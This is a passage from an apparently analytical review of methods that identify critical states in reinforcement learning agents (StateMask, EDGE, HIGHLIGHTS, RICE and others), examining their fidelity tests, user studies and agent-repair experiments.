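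They report that StateMask had the highest fidelity score in every game at every setting, but show the scores only as bar charts. They give exact figures only for a version of EDGE's attack, in which they made the agent act randomly at the top 10% of steps in 500 episodes. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate in percentage points, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

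| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Lazy-MDP | Value-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.90 (1.40) | −63.04 (3.44) | −36.17 (1.15) | −0.40 (0.40) |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.93 (1.81) | −2.64 (0.60) | −28.87 (1.21) | −14.80 (3.20) |
| Kick-And-Defend | −28.37 (1.10) | −10.46 (0.97) | −28.33 (1.76) | −24.57 (1.86) |
| Connect 4 | −35.37 (3.00) | −33.33 (1.56) | −22.57 (1.40) | −26.30 (1.44) |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | −17.24 (0.40) | −0.30 (0.23) | −4.40 (0.25) | −8.07 (0.35) |
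| Breakthrough | −88.73 (1.62) | −6.53 (0.50) | −18.90 (0.36) | −18.00 (1.00) |
| DouDizhu | −29.94 (0.64) | −0.25 (1.71) | −25.20 (0.76) | −18.60 (0.31) |
| StarCraft II | −83.00 (7.21) | −70.00 (14.18) | −72.00 (13.53) | −77.33 (5.69) |

Cheng and colleagues found that StateMask caused the largest drop in wins in all eight games, although it was level with Lazy-MDP in Kick-And-Defend. It also caused the largest drop in reward in CartPole and Pendulum. In Pong and Breakthrough, its lead was many times larger than the spread between runs. In Connect 4, it led EDGE by 2.04 points, less than its own standard deviation of 3.00. In StarCraft II, it led Value-max by 5.67 points, less than either method's standard deviation (7.21 and 5.69). With three runs each, the results from Connect 4 and StarCraft II do not show that StateMask is better than its closest rival.

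In some games, StateMask's lead disappears when the program disturbs more steps. When it disturbed 30% of steps in StarCraft II, all four methods lowered the win rate by 97.00 points. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the drops for StateMask and both value-based scores were within 0.1 points of one another. In Kick-And-Defend, Value-max was slightly ahead of StateMask, with a drop of 74.30 points against 74.10. EDGE stayed far behind in both You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend. In Breakthrough, StateMask kept a wide lead, with a drop of 98.33 points against 42.67 for Value-max, the next best.

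EDGE's figures for You-Shall-Not-Pass also differ sharply between the two papers, although both teams took their agent from the same public collection. Episodes in EDGE's data have at most 200 steps, so the 20 steps that Guo and colleagues disturbed were at least 10% of an episode. Disturbing the steps EDGE chose lowered the win rate by 29.33 points in their test. In the StateMask paper, the drop was only 2.64 points at 10% of steps and 11.68 at 30%. The corresponding figures for Pong agree well, at 64.00 points for 20 steps and 63.04 for 10%. The explanation models may have differed, or the two teams may have chosen the steps differently. Whatever the cause, the disagreement is a reason not to treat EDGE's poor result in You-Shall-Not-Pass as a fixed property of the method.

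The StateMask comparison also lacks a random baseline, in which a program disturbs randomly chosen steps. In Liu and colleagues' Pong tests, random actions in 30 randomly chosen states lowered the win rate by about 50 to 63 points, depending on the agent. Their agents and set-up differed from StateMask's, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they raise the possibility that Lazy-MDP's 36.17 points in Pong were no better than chance, and that EDGE's 63.04 were only a little better.

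### What Value-max leaves untested

Value-max's result in Pong, −0.40 points, is weak evidence about the model-free family because almost none of its methods rank steps by V(s). Cheng and colleagues cite two papers for Value-max, but neither ranks steps by state value. HIGHLIGHTS uses the best action value minus the worst, and the paper by Huang and colleagues uses either the best minus the average or the entropy of the policy.

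The Pong result is consistent with Value-max confusing valuable states with critical ones. In this version, each round ends after one point. The agent's state value is probably highest when its shot is about to get past the opponent, and by then it doesn't matter where the agent moves its paddle, so random actions do no harm. When Cheng and colleagues disturbed the top 30% of steps instead of the top 20%, Value-max's drop rose from 7.06 to 70.13 points, which suggests that the steps that mattered were further down its ranking.

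Value-max is an even stranger baseline because Cheng and colleagues took the absolute value of the baselines' scores. In a game with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a state value of −0.9 then counts as much as one of 0.9, while an evenly balanced position scores close to zero. The top-ranked states are therefore those where the result is nearly certain, which are often the states where a decision can change least. In Pendulum, where returns are never positive, the absolute value reverses the ranking, so the agent's worst states come first.

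Guo and colleagues had already tested V(s) in EDGE's supplement and found that it did badly. They said this was because the value network contains errors and because a state's expected return is not the same as its contribution to the result. They left action values to future work.

The only value gap in the StateMask comparison is the one labelled Lazy-MDP. Jacq and colleagues calculate this gap for a new agent that is penalized for each decision, but Cheng and colleagues applied the formula to the existing target agent. If they weighted all actions equally in the average, the result is the same as Huang and colleagues' best-minus-average measure, so the comparison tests that measure too. The Lazy-MDP gap came close to StateMask in Kick-And-Defend and DouDizhu but fell far behind in Pong and Breakthrough.

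This test may underrate value gaps because, as Cheng and colleagues report, the agents in four of the games, including Pong and Breakthrough, do not supply action values, so the researchers had to approximate them. In five of the ten games, Value-max did more damage than the value gap, although in StarCraft II the difference was within the spread. That would be odd if the approximations were good, because V(s) does not measure the effect of a choice. The comparison does not include best minus worst, the measure behind HIGHLIGHTS.

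### Do value gaps also blur neighbouring steps?

Cheng and colleagues argue that value-based scores do poorly because a value function tends to give similar values to consecutive states, which makes it hard to tell the important steps from the others.

The argument holds for V(s), since the state value never changes along the robot's route, but not for exact value gaps. The actions available in one state can lead to very different futures, even if the state value changes smoothly along the route the agent takes.

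The argument becomes stronger when a program must approximate action values from a network that only estimates V. With one-step rollouts, the value gap is the difference between the estimated values of the next states. If a driving agent chooses a steering angle 20 times a second, one bad choice moves the car by only a few centimetres. The next states therefore look almost the same, and the network might value them at 9.98, 10.00 and 9.99. If the errors in these estimates are around 0.05, the gaps are mostly noise.

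The fidelity test uses only the order of the scores, so small differences are not a problem in themselves. Scores of 9.1, 9.2 and 9.3 rank three steps as clearly as scores of 1, 5 and 9. A ranking fails when the errors in the scores are larger than the true differences. This is more likely when an agent acts many times a second or when its action values are approximations. It is less likely in a board game, where one move can decide the result, and for an agent such as a DQN, which learns action values directly.

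Even an accurate value gap can be a poor guide to the test result, because it measures the effect of one wrong action, while the test takes random actions for many steps in a row. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, a skilled agent can correct almost any single wrong push, so the true value gaps are tiny at most steps. Twenty random pushes in a row may still topple the pole. In this task, random actions at Lazy-MDP's top 10% of steps lowered the reward by 0.50, compared with 127.81 for StateMask.

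### Training and testing with random actions

A mask network learns from how random actions affect the return. The fidelity test and the attack measure the same effect, using the same agent and environment. StateMask is therefore in effect trained for these tests, while EDGE is trained only on recordings of the agent acting normally.

The result is still useful to somebody who wants to know where random actions do harm. They should prefer a method that has learned this by trying random actions, and being able to collect that experience is an advantage of working in a simulator. But the result shows only that StateMask finds steps where random actions do harm. Other kinds of wrong action could produce a different ranking, so the result doesn't establish that StateMask finds the critical steps in general.

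The robot shows how much depends on this choice. The table gives the average loss when a program replaces the robot's action once.

| Replacement action | Loss at the junction | Loss beside the ledge | Measure with the same values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (from all three) | 6.7 | 3.3 | Best minus average |
| The worst available | 10 | 10 | Best minus worst |
| The second best | 10 | 0 | Action gap |

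If the action values are exact, each value-based measure perfectly predicts the effect of one kind of disturbance. A test with random actions therefore favours best minus average and mask networks, while a test with the worst action would favour HIGHLIGHTS. A safety inspector worried about a single catastrophic error would learn more from a worst-action test, but none of these papers reports such a test.

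The mask network's training also only partly matches the fidelity test. The network learns to randomise the unimportant steps together, while the test randomises the important ones and leaves the rest alone. The two can disagree when one decision can make up for another, as with the robot that needs only one of two keys. A perfect mask may mark only the step with the second key as critical. If the test then randomises only that step, the robot still has the first key and reaches its goal, so the mask fails the test there even though its training succeeded.

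Cheng and colleagues' survey describes a reverse form of the test, where researchers disturb the steps rated unimportant and check that performance hardly changes. A mask network is trained for almost exactly this objective. StateMask's small errors in return on this kind of test, 5.17% on average, show that the training worked, but comparing StateMask with other methods on the same measure would heavily favor it.

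### Unfamiliar states

The fidelity test runs the environment again, so every state in it is physically possible, but the agent might never reach some of those states on its own. If the program sends random commands to the 17 joints of a running humanoid for 20 steps, the humanoid will probably end up off balance or on the ground, in positions that a trained agent seldom or never reaches. The agent then has to continue with a policy that it did not learn for such positions.

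The return may then drop because the agent's original decisions during those steps were important, or because the agent is bad at recovering from unfamiliar states. Part of the second effect is unavoidable, since action values also depend on how well the agent copes after a wrong action. One random action usually leads to a state close to familiar ones, but after 20 or 60, the result depends more on how well the agent recovers.

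A milder disturbance than random actions could reduce the problem. Using the agent's second choice, or the action of an earlier version of the agent, would keep the episode closer to states the agent encountered in training. The test would then measure which decisions mattered compared with plausible alternatives. Random actions are better suited to other questions, such as when a motor fault would do the most harm.

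Chance can also change the return. Replaying the recorded actions leads back to the same state only if the environment and any opponents respond as they did before. RICE acknowledges that random transitions can prevent this outside a simulator. The agent's policy may also be random, so the agent could lose a game on the second attempt that it won on the first, even without any disturbance. A control run, which replays to the same point and lets the agent continue undisturbed, would show how much of the change is due to chance, but neither the EDGE nor the StateMask version of the test includes one.

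### Scattered decisions

The fidelity test disturbs only one continuous stretch of steps, but critical decisions often lie far apart. In the Connect 4 game that the agent won, StateMask flagged the opening move and the last two. The test would disturb only the last two, because they form the longest unbroken run. A method that wrongly flagged some other early move along with the same last two would therefore get the same score.

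A method can also score well by flagging a long stretch that includes unnecessary steps. If the robot's junction is in the middle of ten flagged steps, random actions during all ten will usually cause a failure, and the score does not show that the other nine were harmless. The penalty for length only partly offsets this.

Guo and colleagues list using a single stretch as a limitation and suggest using several. The attack disturbs every flagged step instead, but it cannot show which ones caused the loss. Its result also depends on how the steps are arranged, as well as how important they are. Ten consecutive random actions can do more damage than ten that are spread out, because the agent cannot correct itself in between. A method that flags consecutive steps may therefore look better than one that flags the most important single decisions. Testing the flagged steps one at a time, and then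 together, would separate the effect of importance from that of arrangement.

### Later comparisons

RICE provides the random baseline that StateMask's comparison lacked. Cheng and colleagues compared both mask networks with randomly chosen steps on eight tasks, again with 500 trajectories and three seeds. The two networks had similar fidelity scores, and both beat random selection in all eight tasks, though the paper gives these results only as charts. Since every method had to choose a window of the same width, this is good evidence that mask networks find stretches where random actions do more harm than usual.

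RICE's fidelity comparison does not include a value gap calculated from the agent's own estimates or from rollouts. This omission matters because Cheng and colleagues describe their mask network as approximating a value gap. A mask network can take hours to train, and the RICE results do not show how much more accurate it is than calculating the gap directly.

Liu and colleagues compared their Deep State Identifier directly with EDGE, a method from a different research team. They report that in an attack on a Pong agent, their method lowered the win rate by about 78 points and EDGE lowered it by 65, a relative gain of 18.63%. The improvement is substantial, but it comes from one game and was measured by the developers of the winning method. The 2025 papers on EMAI and MAGIC-MASK, which compare mask networks for teams of agents, were also written by the developers of the winning methods.

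No independent benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to test value gaps, models trained on recordings and mask networks on the same agents. EDGE, AIRS, StateMask and RICE come from overlapping groups of researchers, who also developed the usual test. The results from these four methods justify using a mask network to find where random actions do harm, if a simulator is available. They do not establish that mask networks beat the value gaps that HIGHLIGHTS and Huang and colleagues actually proposed. A DQN agent would suit that comparison because its own network outputs the action values, so nobody would have to approximate them.

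## Do critical states help people understand an agent?

Fidelity tests do not involve people. To find out whether people learn from the steps a method flags, researchers show them clips or images of those steps and then give them a task, such as picking the better of two agents, deciding when to take over from an agent, or working out what an agent is trying to achieve. Many studies also ask people how confident or satisfied they feel, but the answers often do not match how well they did.

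### Choosing the better agent

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS, which selects clips by the difference between the best and worst action values, on three Pacman agents. The agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose which agent they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

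In the first experiment, 40 people compared every pair of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips of random moments, and the first clips of the agent's play. The odds of a correct choice were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12.09 times as high as with the first clips. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so multiplying the odds by 2.38 would raise a 60% success rate to 78%.

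The ratio of 12.09 partly reflects how misleading the first clips were. Amir and Amir suggest that the best agent took more risks early in the game, which made it look likely to lose. Against random clips, a fairer baseline, HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. The two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and the best and worst were easy to tell apart even with random clips.

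The second experiment had 48 participants and added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that avoids similar clips. Compared with random clips, the odds of a correct choice were 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Diversity helped most when participants compared the two weaker agents, where the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Participants' comments suggest that this may be because the diverse summary of the weakest agent included a clip of a ghost catching Pacman, which people often mentioned when they chose the other agent.

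Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, repeated the test with neural-network agents and 133 participants. They had to change the importance measure because the agents had hardly tried some of the nine joystick actions in their version of Pacman, so the lowest action value could be arbitrary. They used the action gap instead, which is the difference between the highest and second-highest action values. The action gap's weakness with tied actions could matter here, because "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect.

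The summaries still helped people identify the better agent. People who saw diverse highlights chose correctly in 2.1 of three comparisons on average, while those who saw randomly drawn clips did so in 1.63. Guessing would give an average of 1.5, which is within the margin of error for the random clips but not for the highlights.

### Why two good agents can look alike

HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips for each agent separately, which becomes a problem when people compare two good agents. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) points out that some states are important because of the task itself, such as those where an agent can reach the goal or avoid a danger. Two competent agents will probably rate the same states highest and take the same correct actions there, so their summaries can be nearly identical even if the agents behave differently almost everywhere else.

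Suppose two robots both choose correctly at the junction and beside the ledge, but the second wanders in the corridor and loses 0.1 reward for each wasted step. After 30 wasted steps, it has earned 3 less than the first. No single wasted step has a value gap near 10, so both summaries show the junction and the ledge, and a viewer would think the robots are equally good.

Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, instead looks for states in which the two agents choose different actions:

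1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the program asks the other agent what it would do.
2. When the choices differ, the program lets the second agent continue in its own way for a few steps, records the result, and then returns it to the leader's path.
3. The program compares the two states that the agents have reached. It puts both agents' action values on a common scale, adds up their estimates for each of the two states, and takes the difference as the importance of the disagreement.
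4. It repeats the process with the roles reversed. Each summary shows the five most important disagreements, leaving out clips that overlap too much.

Comparing the later states filters out disagreements that have no lasting effect. For example, if one driver overtakes on the left and the other on the right, both may end up in the same place.

In the first study, 74 people compared three agents in Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the other two 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs of agents, people who saw disagreement summaries picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS. A single clip seems to explain much of the HIGHLIGHTS group's worse performance. It showed the best agent hopping between logs, and participants described that agent as indecisive.

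The second study asked 45 people to judge agents' preferences rather than their skill. They watched cars that Amitai and Amir had trained with different rewards, and said which car gave higher priority to, for example, keeping its distance. Participants did significantly better with disagreement summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS summaries for one of the two pairs, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of a distance-keeping car happened to show it only in the bottom lane, where the other car was rewarded for driving. The evidence for disagreement summaries is therefore much stronger for choosing the better agent than for describing what each agent is like.

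### Deciding when to take over

A passenger in a self-driving car has only one agent to judge and must decide when to intervene. Huang and colleagues ran two studies of this decision for *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*.

The first study used Pong and had 72 participants. To control what people saw, Huang and colleagues assembled five sets of critical states by hand. One set was correct, and the other four had one error each: in one, the policy moved the wrong way in a critical state; another lacked a critical state; and two included a state that mattered little or not at all. A sixth group saw no states and was told only that the policy won 95% of the time. Everyone then rated their trust in the policy and said whether they would take control in each of six situations.

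The wrong action had by far the strongest effect. Compared with people who saw the correct set, those who saw the wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it, and thought it needed more help. They were also more likely to take control, even in a low-stakes situation. A missing or unnecessary critical state did not significantly change the ratings, and there was only weak evidence that it made people intervene more.

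Seeing correct behaviour did not fully reassure people either. Nearly half of those who saw the correct set would still have taken control in a critical situation, even though they had just seen the policy handle a similar one.

In the second study, 60 people in three groups judged two real driving policies, which Huang and colleagues had trained for 10,000 and 3,000 iterations. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, one saw random states, and one watched a minute of driving. The policies crashed at similar rates, once per 700 time steps and once per 640, but the less trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle.

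People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference. The critical-states group also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but this difference was not significant.

This is the best evidence that critical states help people supervise an agent. Worryingly, though, people who saw critical states intervened less with both policies, including the one with known failures. The significance test also combines seven traffic situations, so it does not show that people took over in the ones the weaker policy could not handle.

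Huang and colleagues leave open what to do with a policy that performs well in training but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect that people should not trust it, because it will probably fail in unfamiliar situations.

### Working out what an agent wants

Huber and colleagues tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to do. They trained one Pacman agent on the normal score, one on rewards for power pills only, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Participants saw either diverse highlights or randomly drawn clips, and half of each group also saw a green saliency map over the screen. They described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it.

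The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. When picking the right objects, people who watched highlights without maps scored 2.5, and those who watched random clips without maps scored 1.5. With maps, the scores were 2.55 and 0.73. Both differences were significant, but adding maps did not significantly improve performance in any comparison. The maps may have helped people describe strategies in their own words. Among people who watched highlights, these descriptions scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

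The written answers suggest that highlight clips helped people name an agent's goal, while the maps helped them notice that it mostly responded to Pacman's immediate surroundings. But many participants never mentioned the maps, and people in the pilot studies misread them. They thought an agent was good if its attention spread across the screen, when it had not yet learned what to look at.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the maps with something more direct. In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate action value for each kind of reward, and the total is their sum:

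Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + …

If changing lanes has an action value of 8, a bar chart might show that 6 comes from the reward for changing lanes and 2 from the reward for speed. Participants saw such charts beside highlights or frequently visited states, or saw clips without charts. They then said which of two rewards the agent prioritized, or that it had no preference.

The charts significantly improved the answers of the 127 people who judged driving agents and the 159 who judged Pacman agents. Highlights without charts beat frequently visited states in Pacman, but not in driving. Once people had the charts, highlights brought no significant further gain overall. They may have helped in close cases. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and people's success in judging it was as follows:

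| What people saw | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highlights with charts | 55% |
| Frequent states with charts | 44% |
| Highlights only | 26% |
| Frequent states only | 18% |

The difference between the top two rows is within the margin of error. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts had an advantage in this task, because they show almost exactly what participants were asked about. The people with charts also saw still images, while the others saw videos. The main practical obstacle is that the agent has to learn the separate values during training, so a developer cannot simply add the charts to an existing agent that learned only a total.

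### Strategic states: where the agent is heading

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, do without value gaps altogether. Their method, SSX, looks for strategic states, the intermediate goals that an agent passes through on its way elsewhere. It has three steps:

1. The program estimates how likely the agent is to move from each state to each other state, and finds the most likely path between every pair.
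2. It groups the states into clusters within which the agent moves easily. It also favours putting a state in a cluster if many of the paths out of that cluster run through it.
3. In each cluster, it chooses strategic states g₁, g₂, … that make the following score as high as possible:

Σ C(gᵢ) − λ Σ γ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

C(g) is the number of most likely paths out of the cluster that pass through g. The second sum runs over pairs of chosen states, and γ is the likelihood of the path between them in whichever direction is more likely. Because γ is high for states that are close together, the penalty λ spreads the choices out. The program adds one state at a time and stops when adding another would improve the score too little.

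In a grid of four rooms, the clusters matched the rooms almost perfectly, and the strategic states were the doors. Larger games have too many states for the program to consider them all, so it considers only those within a few moves (such as six or eight) of the current one.

A strategic state need not be critical. If the robot will pass through the doorway at the end of its corridor whatever it does, the doorway is strategic, but no choice there matters. Luss and colleagues also found critical states that were not strategic. In a small version of Pacman, the states with the largest gap between the values of the best and worst actions were those where Pacman was beside a pill or close to a ghost. The next move mattered a great deal in these states, but the agent was not trying to reach them.

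Luss and colleagues ran a user study comparing SSX with VIPER, a method that summarises a policy as a decision tree. They drew VIPER's rules as game boards to make them easier to read. Each participant saw ten explanations from each method and, for each one, said whether the agent was trying to eat food or hunt the ghost, or marked the explanation as unclear. After removing five probable duplicates from 37 responses, the researchers found that participants were significantly more accurate with SSX. Participants marked fewer than 5% of the SSX explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of VIPER's.

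Luss and colleagues present this as a test of how well people predict behaviour, but participants only had to recognise which of two overall goals the agent had, not predict what it would do next. The study also did not include value-gap clips, so it does not show whether strategic states explain an agent better than critical states do.

### Preference, confidence and understanding

In the StateMask paper, Cheng and colleagues asked 41 people which explanation best matched their intuition. They recruited the participants by convenience sampling, which means asking whoever is easy to reach. Of the participants, 29% were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published on it, 51% knew something about it, and 20% had never heard of it. The participants compared videos of Kick-And-Defend in which StateMask, EDGE and two value-based scores had each highlighted the critical steps.

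In the study, 71% of participants chose StateMask for a near-optimal agent, and 59% chose it for a weaker one. Both shares are far above the 25% each method would get if all four were equally good. Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask better helps users understand an agent's policy, but the study did not measure understanding.

An explanation is supposed to describe the agent, but people judge it using their intuition about the game. In Kick-And-Defend, most viewers would expect the kick to decide the outcome. Suppose a particular kicker wins mainly because an odd early movement makes the goalkeeper fall over. A faithful explanation would highlight that movement, but viewers would prefer a wrong one that highlighted the kick. Testing whether explanations match intuition therefore penalises them for revealing something surprising, which is when people most need them.

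People's predictions can be checked against what the agent does. If they correctly predict how it will act in a new situation after seeing an explanation, they have learned something about the agent, whether or not the explanation seemed natural to them. Picking the better of two agents is an easier test that also has a right answer.

Confidence and satisfaction are no substitute for such tests. The table compares how people performed with how they felt. "No difference" means the researchers found no significant difference.

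| Study and comparison | Correct answers | How people felt |
|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir, first experiment: HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes | More with HIGHLIGHTS | No difference in confidence |
| Amir and Amir, second experiment: HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | More with HIGHLIGHTS | No difference in confidence |
| Amir and Amir, second experiment: diverse against plain highlights, easiest pair | No difference | More confident with diverse highlights |
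| Huber and colleagues: highlights against random clips, choosing an agent | More with highlights | No difference in satisfaction |
| Huber and colleagues: highlights against random clips, picking objects | More with highlights | More satisfied with highlights |
| Amitai and Amir, Frogger: disagreements against HIGHLIGHTS | More with disagreements | No difference in confidence or satisfaction |
| Septon and colleagues, driving: charts against no charts | More with charts | No difference in confidence or satisfaction |

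In five of the seven comparisons, people did better but were no more confident, and in another, only their confidence increased. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers cannot tell what a short summary has left out, so they think they have seen enough. This is a risk when deciding whether to deploy an agent, because a poor set of clips can leave people as sure of their judgement as a good one.

### What a clip leaves out

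A clip shows what the agent did, but not why. If Pacman turns towards a ghost, it may be hunting the ghost or heading for a pill behind it. The value gap used to select the clip cannot distinguish these explanations, because it measures how much depends on the move, not which rewards the agent expects. Reward charts explain part of the agent's choice. Saliency maps were meant to explain another part, but most viewers could not use them.

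Clips also do not show how often a situation occurs. Suppose one robot falls off the ledge in one episode out of ten and another in one out of a thousand. HIGHLIGHTS could show one fall for each, because it ranks moments by importance, not frequency. Participants in the Pacman experiments sometimes based their choice on a single event, and Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. A caption such as "1 of 50 games" would be an easy way to do this.

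The most serious omission is how the agent behaves in states the recordings never reach. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested this with an agent that had learned to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms, always starting in the same room. Ten people saw episodes containing the agent's most critical states, identified by the policy's low entropy. Another ten saw random episodes, and a third ten saw what the agent did after a separate program had steered it to varied places across the grid.

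All three groups then saw the agent start in a different room, where it usually failed, and chose which of three videos showed what it would do. People who had seen critical states chose correctly 15% of the time, and people who had seen random episodes 4%. Those who had seen the agent in varied places did significantly better, at 36%, but this is barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

Seeing the critical states hurt participants' performance in this test. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeds, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The sample was small, with ten people per group, and the three groups did about equally well (63% to 69%) in a second task that only asked them to predict whether the agent would succeed. But the problem does not depend on the sample size, because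 clips can only show states the agent has visited.

Instead of clips, *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) presents a map of the whole policy. This graph groups similar states into nodes and shows the agent's actions as arrows between them. Each node also shows the expected reward and the estimated risk of breaking a safety rule. In a user study with nine conditions, people judged safe and vulnerable agents under attack, and they understood the agents better from this graph than from explanations of single decisions. An earlier version without the risk estimates worked about as well, so the overview seems to have helped more than the added numbers. The graph is still limited by the episodes used to build it, because it cannot include states the agent never reached in them.

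## Do critical states show why an agent fails, and can they improve it?

A developer whose agent keeps failing can look among its critical states for the decision that went wrong, then train the agent to make a better one. However, a high importance score means only that a decision mattered, so the agent may have chosen correctly in that state.

### A winning move and a blunder can look the same

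Two of StateMask's Connect 4 games illustrate the problem. The mask network flagged the second-to-last move in both, although the agent won one game and a weaker agent lost the other. In the first game, that move left the opponent with no defence. In the second, the weaker agent played the seventh column, but would have still had a chance if it had played the second.

The scores do not distinguish decisive moves from blunders, and the result of the game is only a rough guide to which is which. An agent can win despite a mistake, or play every critical state correctly and still lose to a better opponent. In the lost game, the StateMask team found the better column by studying the board. Finding a better move this way is much harder in a game as complex as StarCraft II.

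A repair method therefore has to find both the critical state and a better action to take there. Tan and colleagues get the action from a language model. Most other methods return the agent to the critical state and train it further from there.

### Training from the critical steps

EDGE proposes a simple way to repair an agent. A program replays a lost game up to the critical steps and tries random actions until one leads to a win. It stores the state and the winning action in a table, which overrides the agent whenever that state recurs. When the StateMask team tested this repair with four explanation methods, it did not change the win rate in Kick-And-Defend and added at most 0.75 percentage points in You-Shall-Not-Pass. The repair probably helps so little because an agent that observes 380 continuous numbers almost never meets exactly the same state twice.

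StateMask's own repair also replays the game to the start of the critical steps, but then trains the agent from there to the end of the game. The agent can apply what it learns to similar states. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, when each explanation method was used to choose the steps.

| Game | EDGE | Value-max | Lazy-MDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +1.13 | +0.53 | +1.47 | +1.87 |
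| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +0.07 | +1.07 | +0.12 | +2.42 |
| Kick-And-Defend | +1.03 | +0.70 | +0.97 | +1.37 |
| Connect 4 | +2.00 | +1.47 | +1.33 | +2.40 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | +0.03 | +0.23 | +0.20 | +2.47 |
| DouDizhu | +0.00 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.47 |

StateMask came first in every game, but the gains are small. The gain of 0.47 percentage points in DouDizhu amounts to seven extra wins in 1,500 test games, played in three rounds of 500.

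Strong agents have little room to improve, so the team repeated the experiment with weak ones. The gains with StateMask rose to 13.60 points in Pong, 10.26 in Kick-And-Defend, 37.60 in Connect 4 and 69.00 in Breakthrough. The choice of steps seems to have mattered in Pong, where EDGE and Value-max added less than 6 points, but hardly at all in Breakthrough, where the other three methods added between 65.80 and 68.80 points.

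Most of these agents were only half-trained, so they might have improved a lot from any further training. The experiment does not include agents that continued training from the usual starting position, or agents that restarted from randomly chosen steps. Without these comparisons, we can't tell how much of the 69 points came from the explanation.

### RICE: mixing ordinary and critical starts

In RICE, Cheng and colleagues argue that training only from critical states makes an agent good at those states and worse at the task as a whole. Their method mixes the two kinds of start:

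1. With probability p, a program runs the agent through an episode, scores every state with the mask network and resets the simulator to the highest-scoring one. Otherwise, the episode starts as usual.
2. The agent plays on from there. It receives its normal reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.
3. PPO updates the agent, and the process repeats.

The bonus uses two networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each state into a set of numbers, while the other learns to predict those numbers. The bonus is λ times the squared prediction error, which is large for states the agent has rarely visited and shrinks as they become familiar.

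Cheng and colleagues tested the parts separately on an agent that alters malicious files until a detector no longer recognises them. The table shows how often the files got past the detector in 500 attempts.

| Further training | Tested from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usual start | 33.8% |
| Usual starts | Usual start | 38.8% |
| Critical states only | Critical states | 50.8% |
| Critical states only | Usual start | 36.2% |
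| Mixed starts | Usual start | 58.4% |
| Mixed starts and exploration bonus | Usual start | 68.2% |

They regard the fall from 50.8% to 36.2% as evidence of overfitting. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because starting partway through may simply be easier, and they did not test the original agent from the critical states. Better evidence is that an agent trained only from critical states did slightly worse than one given ordinary further training when both were tested from the usual start. Across all their tasks, a p of 0.25 or 0.5 generally worked best.

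### What the theory behind RICE assumes

Cheng and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the retrained agent can fall short of the best possible one:

V*(ρ) − V′(ρ) ≤ O( ε/(1−γ)² × maxₛ d*(s)/d̂(s) )

The left side is the difference in expected return between the best policy and the retrained agent, from the usual starting states ρ. On the right, ε is an upper bound on how much the retrained agent could still gain, on average, by improving single actions. The ratio divides how often the best policy visits a state, d*(s), by how often the critical-state sampling produces it, d̂(s). It is large when the best policy often visits a state from which the agent rarely trains.

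The argument needs three assumptions. One is that random actions are on average no better than the agent's own, which the mask network's training also assumes. Another is that the original agent already visits every state the best policy visits, so that the ratio is finite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that RICE does not work well for agents with very poor coverage, because the explanation then has nothing useful to select.

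They also assume that a policy with a higher return covers the best policy's states at least as well as a policy with a lower one. They check this only for a problem with two states, and counterexamples are easy to construct. Suppose one robot takes a passage with a reward of 6 in 99% of episodes and a passage with a reward of 10 in the rest, for an average return of 6.04. A second robot takes the passage with a reward of 10 half the time and reaches a dead end with no reward otherwise, so its average return is 5. The best policy always takes the passage with a reward of 10, which is 100 times as often as the first robot does but only twice as often as the second. The second robot therefore covers the best policy's states better, despite its lower return.

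Another step in the proof treats selecting critical states as equivalent to sampling from a better policy, one that gives more weight to good actions. But a deterministic agent always takes the same action in a given state, so giving that state more weight cannot change the action, and the step provides no better policy. Even where all the assumptions hold, a lower limit on the shortfall does not guarantee a better agent, so the case for RICE depends on its experiments.

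### Would random restart states do as well?

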